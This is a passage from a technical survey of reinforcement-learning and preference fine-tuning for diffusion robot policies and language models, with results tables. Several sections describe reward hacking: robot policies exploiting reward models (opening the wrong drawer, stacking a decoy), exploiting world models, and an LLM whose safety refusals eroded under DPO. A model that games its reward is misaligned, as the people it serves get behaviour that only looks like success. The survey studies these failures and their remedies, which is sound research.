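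FPO still raised success in simulation, from about 40% to 65% on a task in which two arms pass a cube between them. On LIBERO, a benchmark of household manipulation tasks, FPO averaged 87.2%, compared with 85.5% for π0-FAST, a related model trained only by imitation. This comparison does not include the original π0, which was FPO's starting point, so it does not show how much FPO improved the model. On one LIBERO task, replacing the loss-based ratio with a standard reinforcement-learning update lowered success from 78.5% to 32.4%.

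As training proceeded, the actor's outputs narrowed from a wide spread to a compact cluster. Lyu and colleagues present this as a sign of precision. It could equally be a loss of diversity, and they did not count how many ways of doing each task the actor retained.

### Steering the starting noise

*Diffusion steering via reinforcement learning* (DSRL) leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and uses a deterministic sampler. It trains a small network to choose the starting noise based on the observation. *OGPO* (2026) explains that the noise then serves as the action and the frozen policy becomes part of the environment. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can train the small network without computing a probability or gradient for any denoising step.

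DSRL makes promising starting noise more common, which the standard penalized objective cannot do, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed for images. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced the method, reports strong performance in simulation and on real robots.

DSRL can only choose among movements that the frozen policy can already make. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on a simple two-dimensional task by moving the goals away from the demonstrated ones. With the larger of two shifts, DSRL succeeded 33% of the time and DPPO 100%, averaged over three training runs.

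### Conditioning on advantage

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA model to distinguish better actions from worse ones, then prompts it to produce the better ones. The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A value network learns to predict the total remaining reward, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. If the network predicts 300 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts only 200, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction, and the actions it took in between have an advantage of 50.

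An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Training adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input and otherwise uses ordinary imitation, on good and bad attempts alike. In use, the input always says "positive". By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is

π(x | c, positive) = π(x | c) · P(positive | x, c) / P(positive | c)

This reweights the original policy, as the tilted distribution does, but the weight is the probability that an action is labelled positive instead of exp(r/β). Suppose a robot uses two grasps equally often, and 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second are labelled positive. The new policy uses the first grasp 75% of the time and the second 25%. Since 40% of grasps are labelled positive overall, no grasp can become more than 2.5 times as common. Classifier-free guidance can strengthen the effect,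 but Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can lead to aggressive movements.

Real robots trained with the method folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. On the hardest tasks, successful completions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. People judged which attempts had succeeded, and experts sometimes took over to correct mistakes, so the gains come from the whole procedure, not advantage conditioning alone.

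On the same robot data, advantage conditioning did considerably better than a version of PPO that estimated likelihoods from the denoising loss. Much of that data came from earlier policies, which suits imitation better than it suits PPO, so the result is weak evidence of how well DPPO works when trained on fresh attempts in a simulator.

### How many ways of doing a task survive?

Longhini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about diversity. In their Avoid task, a simulated arm must cross a table past several obstacles by one of 24 possible routes. They counted a route as solved if the policy succeeded on at least 80% of its attempts along it. The pretrained policy solved 20 routes. After fine-tuning, DPPO solved 6.3 on average, DSRL solved 2, and a residual controller, which adds small learned corrections to a frozen policy's actions, solved 1. Overall success was between 98%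 and 100%, so the success rate did not reflect the loss of routes.

That version of DPPO used two denoising steps. A version closer to the original, which tuned the last ten, kept a single route.

The table shows how evenly each policy spread its attempts over the different ways of doing a task, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 (always the same way) to 1 (all ways equally often).

| Task | Possible ways | Pretrained | DPPO | DSRL | Residual controller |
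|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: touch a ball from either side of a bar | 2 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Lift: stand a peg upright by either end | 2 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Avoid | 24 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ANYmal: walk on four legs to any of four goals | 4 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen: complete three of four chores in any order | 24 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

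Collapse was common but not universal. On Reach, every method still solved the task from both sides, although DPPO sometimes favoured one side. DSRL kept both ways of lifting the peg but succeeded in only 78% of attempts, while the other methods reached at least 99%.

Longhini and colleagues suggest that the policy collapsed on Avoid because the task's routes differ in length. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 if it arrives after 100 steps and 0.22 if it arrives after 150. As with images, the optimum without a KL penalty is a single route.

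Unequal rewards cannot be the whole explanation. In the two-dimensional task, all four goals offered the same reward, yet DPPO reliably reached just 2.3 of them and DSRL reached one when Longhini and colleagues moved the goals only slightly from their demonstrated positions. Policy gradients can increase the lead of whichever good output is already more common, as the earlier two-image calculation showed.

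### A bonus for recognizable behaviour

To preserve more routes, Longhini and colleagues give the policy a code z at the start of each attempt and hold it fixed. A steering network chooses the noise from the observation and the code. A classifier q then tries to guess the code from the states that the robot visits, and each state earns the bonus

λ · ( log q(z | state) − log p(z) )

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that code and λ sets the strength. With eight equally likely codes, a certain and correct guess earns 2.08 at λ = 1, and a guess no better than chance earns nothing. Averaged over attempts, the part in brackets is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The policy therefore gains by doing something recognizably different for each code. Training uses the bonus alone at first, so that the policy separates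 its behaviours before the task reward can favour one of them.

On Avoid, the bonus raised the number of solved routes to 7.3 for the residual controller, 9.7 for DPPO and 10 for DSRL, still at most half of the original 20. Success rates were between 94% and 100%. The bonus restored both ways of lifting the peg for the residual controller but not for DPPO. In the kitchen, DSRL with the bonus solved 2.3 sequences instead of one, but its success rate fell from 99% to 82%. The classifier can distinguish codes by small differences along the same route, so several codes sometimes lead to the same behaviour. On ANYmal, simpler bonuses for randomness and for visiting unfamiliar states did not help.

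### Collapse before any reward

Some policies lose diversity while they are still learning to imitate. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Push-T, in which a robot must turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees. Clockwise and anticlockwise pushes work equally well. The researchers paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so the data could not favour either direction.

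Even so, a policy went in one direction in 97.6% of its attempts on average, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied between training runs, so the task did not cause the preference.

The sampler did not cause the failure either. Zhang and colleagues computed an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations, and with the same sampling steps it produced both directions about equally often. They trace the failure to what the network learns when ordinary training pairs each action chunk with random noise. Robot actions have few dimensions and form tight clusters, so noisy versions of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes overlap heavily. The network learns to predict something in between and barely responds to differences in the noise. At the noise level where the two directions should separate, its prediction varied only 5.6% as much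 as the ideal denoiser's.

Their remedy matches each action chunk in a batch with a nearby noise sample, so that different regions of the noise correspond to different actions. On Push-T, the policy took the less common direction in 35% of attempts, up from 2.4%, with no loss of performance. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the ordinary policy always used the same arm, while the new one used each arm half the time. But success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other, with a single training run per method. In simulation, the new policy recovered a way of rotating an object that the ordinary policy never used, but that rotation succeeded only 40% of the time.

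In Longhini and colleagues' tasks that can be done in two ways, the pretrained policies used both ways almost equally, so imitation does not always make a policy collapse onto one. Still, a study that compares a fine-tuned policy only with the demonstrations, and not with the pretrained policy, could blame the reward for a loss of diversity that happened during pretraining.

### Is dropping the longer route a failure?

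Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy that always takes the shortest route may fail if an obstacle or a change in the workspace later blocks that route, because the policy has lost the alternatives. If the only aim is to get past the obstacles, this behavior still looks like an improvement, because the robot finishes sooner and people nearby can predict its movements.

Suppose a second route takes 50% longer, and something blocks the shorter one in 10% of attempts. A policy that always takes the shorter route succeeds 90% of the time. One that picks between the routes with equal probability succeeds 95% of the time, but its average route is 25% longer. A policy that takes the longer route only when it sees the obstacle always succeeds, and its average route is only 5% longer. Fine-tuning therefore needs to preserve the policy's ability to take the longer route when the shorter one is blocked.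 The entropy scores above measure how often a policy uses each route, so this ideal policy would score as fully collapsed in an unobstructed scene.

The available disturbance tests do not show that collapse to one goal lowers a policy's success rate. Longhini and colleagues added noise to the walking robot's observations and, in a separate test, disabled a joint in one leg. The DSRL policy that walked to only one goal succeeded in 100% of attempts with noise and 98% with the disabled joint. With the diversity bonus, DSRL succeeded in 96% and 69%, though it reliably reached all four goals with noise and two with the disabled joint. Neither disturbance blocked the collapsed policy's path to its goal, so these tests do not address the main argument for keeping a fallback.

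The fine-tuning method also affects whether a lost route can be recovered. DSRL and residual controllers leave the pretrained policy intact, so removing the added network restores both the old routes and the old success rate. DPPO changes the policy's weights, so an engineer can recover the old routes only from a saved copy of the original.

### Exploited reward models

A simulator can check whether a drawer is open, but in a real kitchen a person or a reward model usually has to judge success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and an instruction. They used full PPO fine-tuning of the kind introduced by DPPO. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of completion. They then tested the simulation-trained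 policies on a real robot arm.

| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on the reward model Robometer made the robot succeed more often, but also open the wrong drawer more often. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. A reward is hackable in the strict sense if tuning on it makes the model worse than the original. Whether that happened here depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. The policy improved if only success counts, but if each wrong drawer cancels out one success, it became slightly worse in simulation and clearly worse on the real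 arm.

The tilted distribution explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. The starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average, its wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all its attempts 0.32. Most failures hardly moved any drawer and scored low, so training replaced them with attempts that opened the right or wrong drawer. Those failures were easy to tell from successes, which also made Robometer look accurate. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time.

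In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. After training, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

Their fix resets every object the instruction does not name to its original position in the simulator, re-renders the images and scores the new ones with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. This removed nearly all of the problem (last row of the table), but it works only when training in a simulator.

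General-purpose vision-language models can be worse judges. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, training failed mainly because robots learned behaviour that looked like progress but did not solve the task. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy received high rewards on a nut-assembly task without ever succeeding.

### Exploited simulated worlds

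Some researchers train policies inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action. If the prediction is wrong, the policy can be rewarded for something that would not happen in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline world models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. According to the paper's fitted line, a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

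There is little evidence that policies learn to exploit a world model's prediction errors. *PlayWorld* (2026) gives the most direct account: in several runs, the policy drifted towards actions that earned a high reward in the world model but were poor or nonsensical in reality, and long training could lower real-world success. The paper presents these as observations from its experiments, and adds that prediction errors were sometimes less harmful than one might expect.

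Other studies show that better predictions help, which is weaker evidence of exploitation. *HaWMPO* (2026) gave less weight to attempts in which the world model seemed to have invented events. It averaged 63.7% on three groups of LIBERO tasks, 2.8 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. In *GroundedDream* (2026), training in a world model with more accurate physics raised a real two-armed robot's success by 20 points over imitation alone. Training in the uncorrected world model raised it by 8 points, so a world model's errors can remove much of the possible gain without making the robot worse.

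## Robot policies trained on human preferences and corrections

A task reward records whether a robot stacked the blocks, but not whether it stacked them neatly or kept its arm away from a glass. Preference pairs can express these preferences without a hand-written reward. They can also use failed attempts, which ordinary imitation learning discards.

Preference pairs are harder to make for robots than for images. An image model can generate two pictures from the same prompt in seconds. A fair comparison of two action chunks would require the robot to carry out the first, return itself and every object to exactly the same starting state, and then carry out the second. If the robot instead attempts the whole task twice, the two runs soon pass through different states.

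A person can tell which of two runs went better, but that judgement gives little information about any one action. Suppose a run has 50 action chunks and fails because the gripper closes too early in the thirtieth. A negative label on the whole run counts against all 50 chunks, although the first 29 may have been fine. Labelling each action would solve this, but *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) considers it too much work for people.

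### Comparing whole runs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, apply DPO to whole runs. The physics of the scene does not depend on the policy's weights, so it cancels when the tuned policy is compared with the reference. What remains is a sum over the robot's actions, and the implicit reward of a run is

β · Σ_t log( p_θ(a_t | c_t) / p_ref(a_t | c_t) )

where a_t is the action in situation c_t. The loss compares this sum for a better run and a worse one from the same starting scene. It gives every log-ratio in a run the same weight, so it cannot single out the action that caused a failure.

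GRAPE used software instead of human raters to rank the policy's runs. A vision-language model split each task into stages, and GPT-4o wrote cost functions for the stages, covering factors such as collisions. The ranking combined these costs with task success and the policy's log-probability for the run. In the real-robot experiments, the arm attempted each of 15 tasks five times, and the best and worst attempts at each task formed a preference pair.

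On 30 real-world tasks, GRAPE succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 39% for DPO with preferences about individual steps and 32% for imitation. A version with a stricter collision penalty lowered the collision rate in safety tests from 53% to 30%. The results support comparing whole runs rather than individual steps. However, the policy was OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens and can compute their probabilities directly, so the results do not show that the method works with a diffusion policy.

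### Comparing single states

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of diverging runs by comparing single states. A person labelled 1,024 pairs of states for each preference, and a reward model was trained on the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward for an action chunk is the sum of the model's scores for the states it leads to. PPO then trains the diffusion policy, with the same stepwise KL penalty as DPOK. The method suits preferences that can be judged from a single state, such as where the arm is, but not preferences about how smoothly it moves.

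In a simulated stacking task, a preference for centred blocks reduced their final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres, and a preference for aligned blocks reduced the final angle between them from 33 to 21 degrees. Success rose from 88% to 92% and 96%, respectively. In Push-T, a preference for keeping the arm out of one area lowered success from 98% to 90% and doubled the average run time because the robot had to go around the area. Chen and colleagues report that the share of runs entering the forbidden area rose from 0% to 100%, but these figures only make sense as the share that avoided it.

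The learned reward does not measure whether the robot completes the task. In Push-T, a robot that stays out of the forbidden area would score well even if it never touched the block. When Chen and colleagues used a weak KL penalty, the policy followed the preference but its success rate fell sharply. This is over-optimization, because training raised a proxy reward at the expense of the task.

### Learning from wrong labels

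RoDiF makes the strong assumption that if a person prefers one run, each of its action chunks is better than the chunk at the same point in the other run. One label on two 50-chunk runs therefore becomes 50 comparisons. The method stores the denoising steps that produced each chunk and uses their known Gaussian densities, so it does not need denoising error as a substitute for likelihood.

The action chunks in a comparison usually come from different states, which is a problem for DPO because the unknown constant log Z(c) cancels only when both outputs share the same c. When the states differ, the comparison is valid only if the label reflects how good each action was for its own state, and a person watching a whole run is unlikely to judge actions that way.

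Some of these comparisons will therefore be wrong, and people also make mistakes. Plain DPO's extra weight on pairs that the policy orders wrongly then becomes a weakness. If D is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, that weight is sigmoid(−D), which rises from 0.5 at D = 0 to 0.99 at D = −5. RoDiF instead turns each comparison into a soft vote, sigmoid(D), and minimizes

−log sigmoid( Σ sigmoid(D) − ν · (1 − γ) · N )

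where N is the number of comparisons, γ is an estimate of the share of wrong labels and ν is a constant close to 1. A vote's slope falls from 0.25 at D = 0 to 0.007 at D = −5, so a comparison that the policy strongly contradicts has little influence. This protects against wrong labels, but it also makes the policy slow to learn from correct ones that it finds difficult.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the method in simulation by training policies to favour one way of doing a task. In an obstacle task, the share of runs that took the preferred left-hand route rose from 20% to 88% with correct labels, and to 84% when 30% of the labels were flipped. The gains were smaller when the task was to stack three blocks in a preferred order. That share rose from 26% to 52% with correct labels, and to 41% with 30% flipped. Plain DPO did about as well with correct labels but got worse as more were flipped.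 Because the training was meant to eliminate the other routes, losing them does not count as a failure.

The labels were flipped at random, whereas people make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to judge. In two of the five tasks, Vatsa and colleagues also set γ according to the actual share of flipped labels, which nobody would know in practice.

### Keeping the policy close to its data

DPO can ruin a policy even when the preference labels are correct, because its loss constrains only the gap between the policy's errors on the preferred and rejected outputs. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* that the reference model does little to prevent this. The reference model's errors enter the Diffusion-DPO loss as fixed numbers, which change how large a gap the policy needs but do not stop the policy's errors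 on both outputs from rising.

Their method, FKPD, replaces those fixed numbers with the policy's own average error on the whole dataset:

−log sigmoid( −ρ · [ e_θ(x_w) − e_θ(x_l) + μ · ( average e_θ over the dataset − b ) ] )

Here e_θ is the denoising error, ρ and μ are weights, and b is a constant. In the earlier example, the winner's error rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the loser's from 0.10 to 0.20, so the gap changes by −0.08. If the dataset consists of equal numbers of winners and losers with these errors, its average error rises by 0.06. At μ = 1, the quantity in square brackets then falls by only 0.02.

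The table shows how much each policy's success rate or score changed during preference training. The first three tasks involve a simulated arm, and the last three involve simulated walking or running. A script generated the labels.

| Task | FKPD | Diffusion-DPO loss | DPO without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Open a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Press a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
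| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Half-cheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Shan and colleagues also tracked the policy's denoising errors during training on the drawer and walker tasks. With both DPO losses, the errors rose on winners and losers, but more on losers.

The FKPD paper attributes its results to the forward KL divergence, KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), which the dataset term approximates. The DMPO paper blames the forward direction for some of Diffusion-DPO's problems in images. The two claims concern different targets, since DMPO's divergence measures the distance to the preferred distribution and FKPD's measures the distance to the original data. FKPD's experiment also does not isolate the effect of the KL direction, because FKPD keeps training the policy to denoise its data and the Diffusion-DPO loss does not. That difference alone could explain the results.

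### Rewinding the robot

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects pairs of robot movements that start from the same state. An operator watches the robot and intervenes when it is about to fail. The robot moves back to a pose from before the mistake, and a headset shows the operator the camera image from that moment so that they can put the objects back where they were. The operator then steers the robot through the correct movement. This correction becomes the winner of the pair, and the robot's failed attempt becomes the loser.

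The two runs share only their first state, so FlowPRO constructs the missing actions for later states. An action chunk contains 50 commands and lasts one second. For a state on the failed run, the loser is the chunk that the robot carried out. To make the winner, the method finds the most similar state on the correction, based on the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The winner's first 35 commands follow a smooth curve from the failed run to the correction, and the last 15 follow the correction itself. States on the correction have no bad action, so the method uses the same good chunk as both winner and loser. The contrast then cancels out, and the policy learns only to imitate that chunk while staying near the reference.

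The robot does not try out these constructed movements before training, so one could in principle pass through an obstacle. Wu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because each curve typically covers at most about a centimetre. They also start no curves in the last second of a failed run, when collisions are most likely. They report no failures caused by the constructed movements.

The loss gives each chunk an implicit reward r, which is β/2 times the reduction in its denoising loss relative to the reference. It then adds a term for each reward to the DPO loss:

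−log sigmoid( r_w − r_l ) + R(r_w) + R(r_l)

R(r) = −½ · [ log sigmoid(r) + log sigmoid(−r) ]

The added term R is smallest when a reward is zero and grows as the reward moves away from zero in either direction. Rewards of 1 and −1 have the same gap as rewards of −9 and −11, so plain DPO assigns both pairs a loss of 0.13. Adding R for each reward raises the loss to 1.75 for the first pair and 10.13 for the second. If training could set the two rewards freely, it would stop at about 0.76 and −0.76, whereas plain DPO would keep widening the gap. The full method also adds an imitation loss on the winner, weighted three times as heavily as the preference loss.

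The added terms restrict the policy only at the recorded and constructed action chunks. Each round of training also uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so small changes to the policy can add up over several rounds.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Wu and colleagues compared versions of the loss on a real task in which two arms each insert a cosmetics container into a holder. They trained each version for one round on 40 pairs of runs, along with the original demonstrations, and tested it 100 times from each kind of start. In unfamiliar starts, the containers were in areas that the demonstrations never covered.

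| Loss | Familiar starts | Unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
| DPO with imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO with R, no imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Full method | 94% | 91% |

Imitation alone did slightly better than DPO with imitation, although the difference could be chance. The full method beat imitation by a small margin from familiar starts and by a much clearer 16 percentage points from unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this advantage to learning which actions to avoid. But the full method adds both the contrast and R, and they did not test imitation with R alone, so some of the gain could come from staying near the reference policy.

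*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that adding DPO to imitation can hurt performance. While a teacher steers the robot, the software also runs the policy to record what it would have done in the same state, which produces preference pairs without rewinding. Across four simulated tasks with a simulated teacher, policies trained to imitate the corrections succeeded in 88% of attempts on average, and adding a DPO loss lowered this to 69%. Most of the drop occurred on two tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and lifting an object with two arms.

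Li and colleagues' own method makes better use of the rejected action than the DPO loss does. It treats every action within a certain distance of the correction as acceptable, and allows a larger distance when the rejected action was further from the correction. The policy then trains on samples from this acceptable set. This raised average success to 92%. When they added noise to the teacher's actions, the method succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 71% for imitation.

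### Why plain DPO failed

In FlowPRO's plain DPO run, the good action's implicit reward stayed above the bad action's, as intended, but it fell to the order of −100. With the paper's β of 3.5, a reward of −100 means that the denoising loss on the good action is about 57 higher than the reference policy's. The policy had moved away from both actions, though further from the bad one.

Adding imitation kept the winner's reward high, but the loser's reward still fell without limit. Wu and colleagues think this fall also distorted the policy's actions, which would explain why DPO with imitation did not beat imitation alone.

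The paper calls this failure reward hacking, although training used no reward model and the labels do not appear to have been wrong. One could treat the gap between winner and loser as a proxy reward, because it stayed favourable while success collapsed. But that would suggest looking for better labels, which would not fix a loss that allows the model's fit to the winner to get worse.

Off-support drift is a better description because the policy became much worse at denoising both recorded actions, the winner and the loser, so it probably moved towards actions outside its training data. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting actions as implausible and far from both recorded ones. They do not report how likely the reference policy was to generate the resulting actions, so the evidence for drift is indirect.

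### Results on four real tasks

Wu and colleagues also ran the full method for three rounds on four two-armed tasks: inserting the containers, putting a cap on a pen, plugging in a USB lamp and packing a pencil case. They started from two VLA models, π0 and its successor π0.5. Each cell gives the success rate for π0, then π0.5.

| Method | Containers | Pen cap | USB lamp | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
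| Imitation, corrections added to the demonstrations | 88%, 86% | 83%, 86% | 80%, 82% | 83%, 85% |
| Imitation, corrections given more weight | 90%, 93% | 89%, 92% | 85%, 89% | 89%, 87% |
| Advantage conditioning | 94%, 92% | 91%, 94% | 90%, 93% | 90%, 88% |
| Trajectory-level preferences | 92%, 95% | 94%, 93% | 87%, 91% | 88%, 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99%, 99% | 98%, 99% | 92%, 95% | 93%, 93% |

FlowPRO had the highest success rate in all eight comparisons. It beat trajectory-level preferences by 3 to 7 percentage points and advantage conditioning by 2 to 7. Giving the corrections more weight accounted for much of its lead over the simplest form of imitation. Some individual differences could be due to chance, but FlowPRO's advantage over each alternative is statistically significant across all the tasks taken together.

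The two preference-based alternatives adapt earlier methods. The trajectory-level version sums implicit rewards over a run, as GRAPE does, but uses FlowPRO's loss instead of plain DPO. It also trains on only some of the states in each run, because training on a whole run takes too much memory. The advantage-conditioning version omits the value network of π∗0.6 and labels every action in a correction as good and every action in a failed run as bad. FlowPRO therefore made better use of these particular corrections, but the comparison does not show that it would beat the complete π∗0.6 procedure.

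All the FlowPRO experiments used one type of two-armed robot, and the tests of the loss covered only one task, after one round. The method also depends on an operator to notice the coming failure, choose how far to rewind and restore the scene by hand. Restoring the scene is practical when the task involves a pen cap, but not after a drink spills or a glass breaks.

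## Do alignment techniques carry over from one kind of output to another?

Most of the methods in the preceding sections began with language models, and their spread to images, video and robots can look like proof that alignment techniques are general. If they are, a developer can move a technique to a new kind of output and expect similar benefits, similar failures and similar cures. The argument for this rests on four premises:

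- The objective is the same for every kind of output.
- The substitutes that diffusion models use for the likelihood are good enough.
- Training goes wrong for the same reasons.
- The same remedies work.

Language models help check these premises because they compute exact likelihoods. If a failure also occurs in them, the approximations in diffusion training cannot be its only cause.

### The case for generality

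The Bradley–Terry model and the tilted distribution apply to any output that people can compare. The practical evidence is also strong, as the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues counts over 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on Flow-GRPO, covering images, video, speech, 3D shapes, image restoration and robot control. Adapting the techniques from text did require new work on sampling and credit assignment.

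Robotics researchers arrived at a similar solution. *ReinFlow* (2025) adds noise to a deterministic flow policy to make it random, as Flow-GRPO does for image models, but its network learns how much noise to add. In simulated walking tasks, ReinFlow raised the average reward by 135% and took 83% less time than DPPO.

Wang and colleagues apply their compression account of reward hacking to images, wordy chatbot answers and robots that exploit the camera angle. The account explains why some failure is likely but does not predict which one. It would fit almost any gap between a score and what people want, so its fit with all three cases is weak evidence that the failures are alike in more specific ways.

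The shared objective also differs in practice between kinds of output. For text, the KL penalty compares distributions of finished answers. Diffusion methods usually penalize changes to the denoising path, and the starting noise can then prevent the optimal model from matching the tilted distribution. A robot's actions change what it observes next, so small deviations that the penalty allows in each action chunk can add up and lead the robot into situations its demonstrations never covered.

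### The rise and fall of the true reward

Collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for their answers.

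They used two kinds of optimization. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: d · ( a − b · d )

reinforcement learning: d · ( a − b · log d )

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it is about 7.4 times that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

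Random errors alone would not produce this fall. Suppose the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the gold score then rises by half of any increase in the proxy score, so it keeps rising. For the gold score to fall, the errors must grow in the outputs that optimization favours, as when a preference model for images keeps rewarding stronger colours.

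Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

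σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. At p = 1, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

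The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a real reward model also generalizes to answers similar to those it was trained on. Even so, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The proof does not depend on the outputs being text, so it supports the premise of a shared objective, but the experiments cover only text.

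Image models show the same rise and fall. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a reward model scored image latents directly. Its score and PickScore, which was not part of the training reward, rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. *NormGuard* (2026) cites RewardDance, an image method that reduces reward hacking by using a larger reward model. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for text.

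How a model raises its score depends on unintended biases in the reward. The reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* favoured pictures with people, so the image model sometimes added people that the prompt did not mention. The image model also drifted towards an anime style. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a text reward model that had learned to reward apologies, and the language model kept apologizing until training collapsed.

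### Preference pairs in text

DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses. They tried seven values of β and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

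Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n fitted about equally well, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence about the cause. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause may differ from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a separate reward model gives wrong scores to unfamiliar outputs. The DPO loss does not constrain most outputs at all.

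Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. One rater prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers have equal implicit rewards. The reference model meets that condition, but so does a model with probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, even though no rater saw the third answer.

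Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show how harmful this freedom can be. In one experiment, they used DPO to train the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a larger experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

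A simplified version of their theory explains the first result. Place the three words on a scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. A training step moves the model's internal state in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is −0.5 on this scale. Each word's score changes by its position times that movement:

| Word | Position | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | +0.50 |
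| No (winner) | 1 | −0.50 |
| Never (loser) | 1.5 | −0.75 |

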